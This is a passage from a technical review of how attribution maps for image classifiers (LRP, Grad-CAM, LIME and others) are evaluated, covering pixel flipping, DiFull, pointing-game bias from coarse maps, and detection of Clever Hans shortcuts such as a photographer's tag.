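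Mandal and colleagues explain that the leaf fills most of the frame and the evidence is spread across it, so the network still has enough texture after losing one compact area. This accounts for why deletion in map order had little effect, but not fully for why random deletion had more. The random control also deleted scattered pixels instead of a compact area. Suppose a leaf has 100 patches, and the network needs 30 intact ones to recognise the disease. Deleting a compact fifth of the leaf leaves 80 patches intact, while deleting a fifth of the pixels at random damages all 100.

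The reverse test, insertion, starts with the blurred picture and restores pixels in order. A higher score is better, and the maps scored 0.932 and 0.925 against 0.902. Mandal and colleagues consider insertion more informative for pictures of leaves. However, the same difference in shape may have helped the maps this time, because a compact sharp area contains intact texture and scattered sharp pixels do not. A fair control would delete or restore an equally compact area in a random place.

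### Pictures with known answers

In their DiFull ("fully disconnected") test, Rao and colleagues use a grid of four photographs and remove nothing from it. They run the convolutional layers on each photograph separately and give each its own classification layers, so the score for the top-left photograph cannot depend on any pixel in the other three. The bottom-right photograph belongs to the same class as the top-left one, to catch methods that highlight typical features of the class whether or not the score depends on them.

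LRP, integrated gradients and gradient × input were nearly perfect. Occlusion also did well, because covering a disconnected photograph does not change the output. Grad-CAM marked both photographs of the repeated class. Suppose a feature map has an activation of 3 in each of the two photographs, and the gradient is 2 in the first and 0 in the second. Grad-CAM averages the gradients to 1 and assigns 3 to both photographs. Multiplying each activation by its own gradient gives the correct values, 6 and 0.

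Passing DiFull proves that a method put no relevance on regions that could not have affected the score. But the test doesn't check how relevance is distributed within the photograph that could, so a map that coloured that photograph evenly would pass, and gradient × input passes however noisy its map is. Rao and colleagues therefore call a good result necessary but not sufficient.

LRP's success also depends on how the researchers built the network. They cut the connections by setting weights to zero. The z⁺-rule could fail on an equivalent network in which a pixel's effects cancel out instead.

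A synthetic task can supply a known answer for every pixel. Mamalakis, Barnes and Ebert-Uphoff (2022), in *Investigating the fidelity of explainable artificial intelligence methods*, generated 500,000 pictures of 65 × 65 pixels containing circular and square frames. A convolutional network had to decide which kind of frame covered more pixels, and was right on more than 99% of test pictures. Compared with a blank picture, pixels in circular frames are evidence for "more circle" and pixels in square frames are evidence against it.

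The benchmark therefore tests both the sign and the position of the relevance, whereas a localisation score based on positive relevance cannot test the sign. With a positive logit, the z⁺-rule must fail the sign test, because it either marks the square frames as evidence for "more circle" or leaves them blank. A composite with the basic rule in the fully connected layers can at least give the two kinds of frame opposite signs. Mamalakis and colleagues report several problems with the methods they tested, including shattered gradients, maps without a meaningful sign, and no relevance for inputs of zero.

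But the known answer is derived from the task, and the network may solve the task in another way. For example, it could estimate the size of a square frame from its four corners. A faithful map would then mark the corners and score lower for leaving out the sides. Mamalakis and colleagues trained on 450,000 of their pictures to bring the network as close as possible to the intended function, and they accept that it remains an approximation. High accuracy shows that the network gives the right answers, but it is weaker evidence that the network weighs every pixel as the benchmark assumes.

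### Localisation against pixel flipping

Nobody knows the correct relevance of each pixel in an ordinary photograph, so many studies use the object's outline as a substitute. *Playing the Network Backward* (2026) compared this substitute with pixel flipping on 565 ImageNet photographs, using VGG-16 and ResNet-50.

The study's own method is an adjustable version of the αβ-rule with α = 2 and β = 1. A parameter τ controls how strongly relevance concentrates on the largest contributions. Each share is proportional to the contribution raised to the power 1/τ, with positive and negative contributions treated separately. At τ = 1, contributions of 2 and 1 receive shares of 67% and 33%, as in the ordinary rule. At τ = 0.3, they receive 91% and 9%.

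In the table, localisation is the share of absolute relevance inside the object's exact outline. Pixel flipping is the average logit while the first fifth of the pixels is replaced by the picture's average colour, so lower is better. Each method uses the settings that localised best on 50 other pictures.

| Map | Localisation, VGG-16 | Pixel flipping, VGG-16 | Localisation, ResNet-50 | Pixel flipping, ResNet-50 |
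|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adjusted αβ-rule | 0.685 | 9.64 | 0.719 | 4.70 |
| ε-rule | 0.613 | 8.61 | 0.603 | 5.14 |
| Composite with γ-rule | 0.601 | 10.07 | 0.711 | 4.53 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.557 | 12.47 | 0.664 | 6.15 |
| Gradient map | 0.522 | 10.96 | 0.481 | 5.91 |

The adjusted rule localises best on both networks, but the ε-rule gives the best pixel-flipping result on VGG-16 and the γ-rule composite gives the best on ResNet-50. A map that matches an object's outline more closely is therefore not necessarily more faithful to the network. On VGG-16, lowering the adjusted rule's τ from 0.7 to 0.3 likewise improved localisation from 0.643 to 0.685 but worsened the pixel-flipping result from 8.98 to 9.64. The sharper map may have dropped evidence outside the object that the network used.

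The lead in localisation is also smaller than it appears in the table. On VGG-16, raising ε from 0.5 to 1 brings the ε-rule's score to 0.639. On ResNet-50, the best setting was τ = 0.9, which splits relevance 68% to 32% between contributions of 2 and 1, barely different from the ordinary rule. Most of the gain there came from a larger ε, since the ordinary αβ-rule already scored 0.713 with ε at 1.

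Pixel flipping is also an imperfect test. The study ranked pixels by absolute relevance, so when a map correctly marks strong evidence against the class, the test removes those pixels early. Removing them can raise the logit, which counts against the map.

### Maps of equal coarseness

Some of these rankings depend on the size of the pieces the researchers remove. On VGG-16, Grad-CAM did worse than the plain gradient map when they removed single pixels, but better when they removed patches of 39 × 39 pixels (5.64 against 6.47). Similarly, the ε-rule did better than the γ-rule composite with single pixels but worse with patches (5.69 against 5.01). A ranking from one version of the test may therefore depend as much on how well the map's grain matches the removed pieces as on the map itself.

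Coarseness also distorts the pointing game, an older, simpler test than the grid pointing game. A map scores a hit if its highest value lies on the object. LIME and KernelSHAP, two methods that hide random combinations of superpixels and estimate each superpixel's effect, give every pixel in a superpixel the same value. About 1,000 pixels therefore typically share the highest value, and the usual software counts a hit if any of them touches the object. If only 100 of them lie on the object, the map still scores a hit, although a pixel chosen at random from the region would miss nine times out of ten.

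*Playing the Network Backward* repeated the game in two ways. The first scored each map by the chance that a pixel drawn at random from its maximum lies on the object. The second averaged every map over cells of 16 × 16 pixels before scoring, so that all the maps had equally large maxima.

| Map | VGG-16, usual rule | VGG-16, single pixel | VGG-16, cells | ResNet-50, usual rule | ResNet-50, single pixel | ResNet-50, cells |
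|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.972 | 0.826 | 0.899 | 0.926 | 0.729 | 0.844 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.954 | 0.826 | 0.894 | 0.965 | 0.825 | 0.912 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.830 | 0.823 | 0.920 | 0.873 | 0.862 | 0.959 |
| ε-rule | 0.832 | 0.832 | 0.906 | 0.775 | 0.775 | 0.880 |
| Composite with γ-rule | 0.692 | 0.692 | 0.908 | 0.842 | 0.842 | 0.958 |
| Adjusted αβ-rule | 0.736 | 0.736 | 0.873 | 0.763 | 0.763 | 0.912 |

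Drawing single pixels removed most of the superpixel methods' advantage. With equal cells, Grad-CAM and the γ-rule composite overtook them on both networks. The composite's score rose from 0.692 to 0.908 on VGG-16, so its highest pixel often missed the object even though its highest cell was on it. The lenient rule raises all the scores in the cell columns, so they can be compared with each other but not with the single-pixel scores.

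### A fair test for an attention area

An attention area has the same advantage as a superpixel whenever someone compares it with a map of scattered pixels, as in the SR map's similarity score. A fair test has to give every method areas of the same size and grain, and it has to measure the network's output instead of the area's appearance. It could work like this:

1. Average each map over the same cells. Start from the highest cell and keep adding the highest neighbouring cell until the area covers a fixed share of the picture, such as 5%.
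2. Cover the area and record the drop in the logit. Do this with a blur and again with values estimated from the surroundings, in case the result depends on the filling.
3. Move the same shape to other places in the picture and cover those instead.
4. Record the logits of a few other classes, to see whether covering the area simply lowers everything.

The claim that the network relied on an area is credible if covering that area lowers the logit clearly more than covering most of its shifted copies does. For the SR map, the most important baseline is a blurred version of the relevance map it started from. If areas from the blurred map lower the logit just as much, the saliency detector contributes nothing to the choice of area. Another useful baseline is the area that the detector selects from the photograph itself, without the network.

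An attention area can fail the covering test even if it contains information the network can use. If a dog's two eyes carry the same information, covering one may change nothing, although covering both would. Blurring everything except the area would show whether the area is enough on its own. For the diseased leaves, an attention area might fail the covering test but pass this one if the network could classify the image from that area but didn't need it.

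### The photographer's tag

The best-known claim about a region to pass a test of this kind is that a classifier relied on a photographer's tag to recognise horses. The classifier, a Fisher vector model of the older type that Lapuschkin and colleagues compared with a deep network, was trained on PASCAL VOC 2007 photographs. About a fifth of the horse pictures carried the tag, and LRP gave it high relevance. In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (2019), Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues edited the pictures. The classifier no longer recognised the horse once they removed the tag, and its answer changed from "car" to "horse" when they pasted the tag onto a picture of a car.

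This is much stronger evidence than a heatmap or a drop in pixel flipping, because the researchers removed the specific cause that the heatmap suggested and also added it to a car picture. A small tag in a corner looks natural, so the classifier was probably not reacting to the unfamiliarity of the edited pictures, and general damage to a car picture would not make the classifier label it a horse. The edits do not show how often the classifier depended on the tag, which would take the same test on many pictures.

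Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, examined shortcuts of this kind in image classifiers. One of their cases closely resembles the horse experiment. They added a watermark to portraits, made it bolder on most of the smiling faces, and trained a network to recognise smiles. Because they had planted the shortcut, they knew what a good map should show. In some LRP maps for "smiling", the watermark had strong positive relevance and the mouth had hardly any. In a portrait of someone not smiling, the mouth correctly counted towards "not smiling", while a bold watermark counted against it.

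Delzer and Bender warn against concluding that a network uses no shortcut after looking at only a few maps, because many pictures may not contain the shortcut. Spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy) addresses this by grouping the relevance maps of a whole dataset by similarity. In a set of handwritten zeros, half of them coloured red, it separated the pictures that the network recognised by colour from those it recognised by shape. It was less effective with more complex features and when very few pictures did not follow the pattern.

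They also compared ways of correcting the networks. Counterfactual knowledge distillation was the most consistently effective. It adds edited pictures to the training data so that the shortcut no longer predicts the class. But choosing settings for any of the methods was unreliable, because the validation pictures contained so few exceptions to the shortcut.
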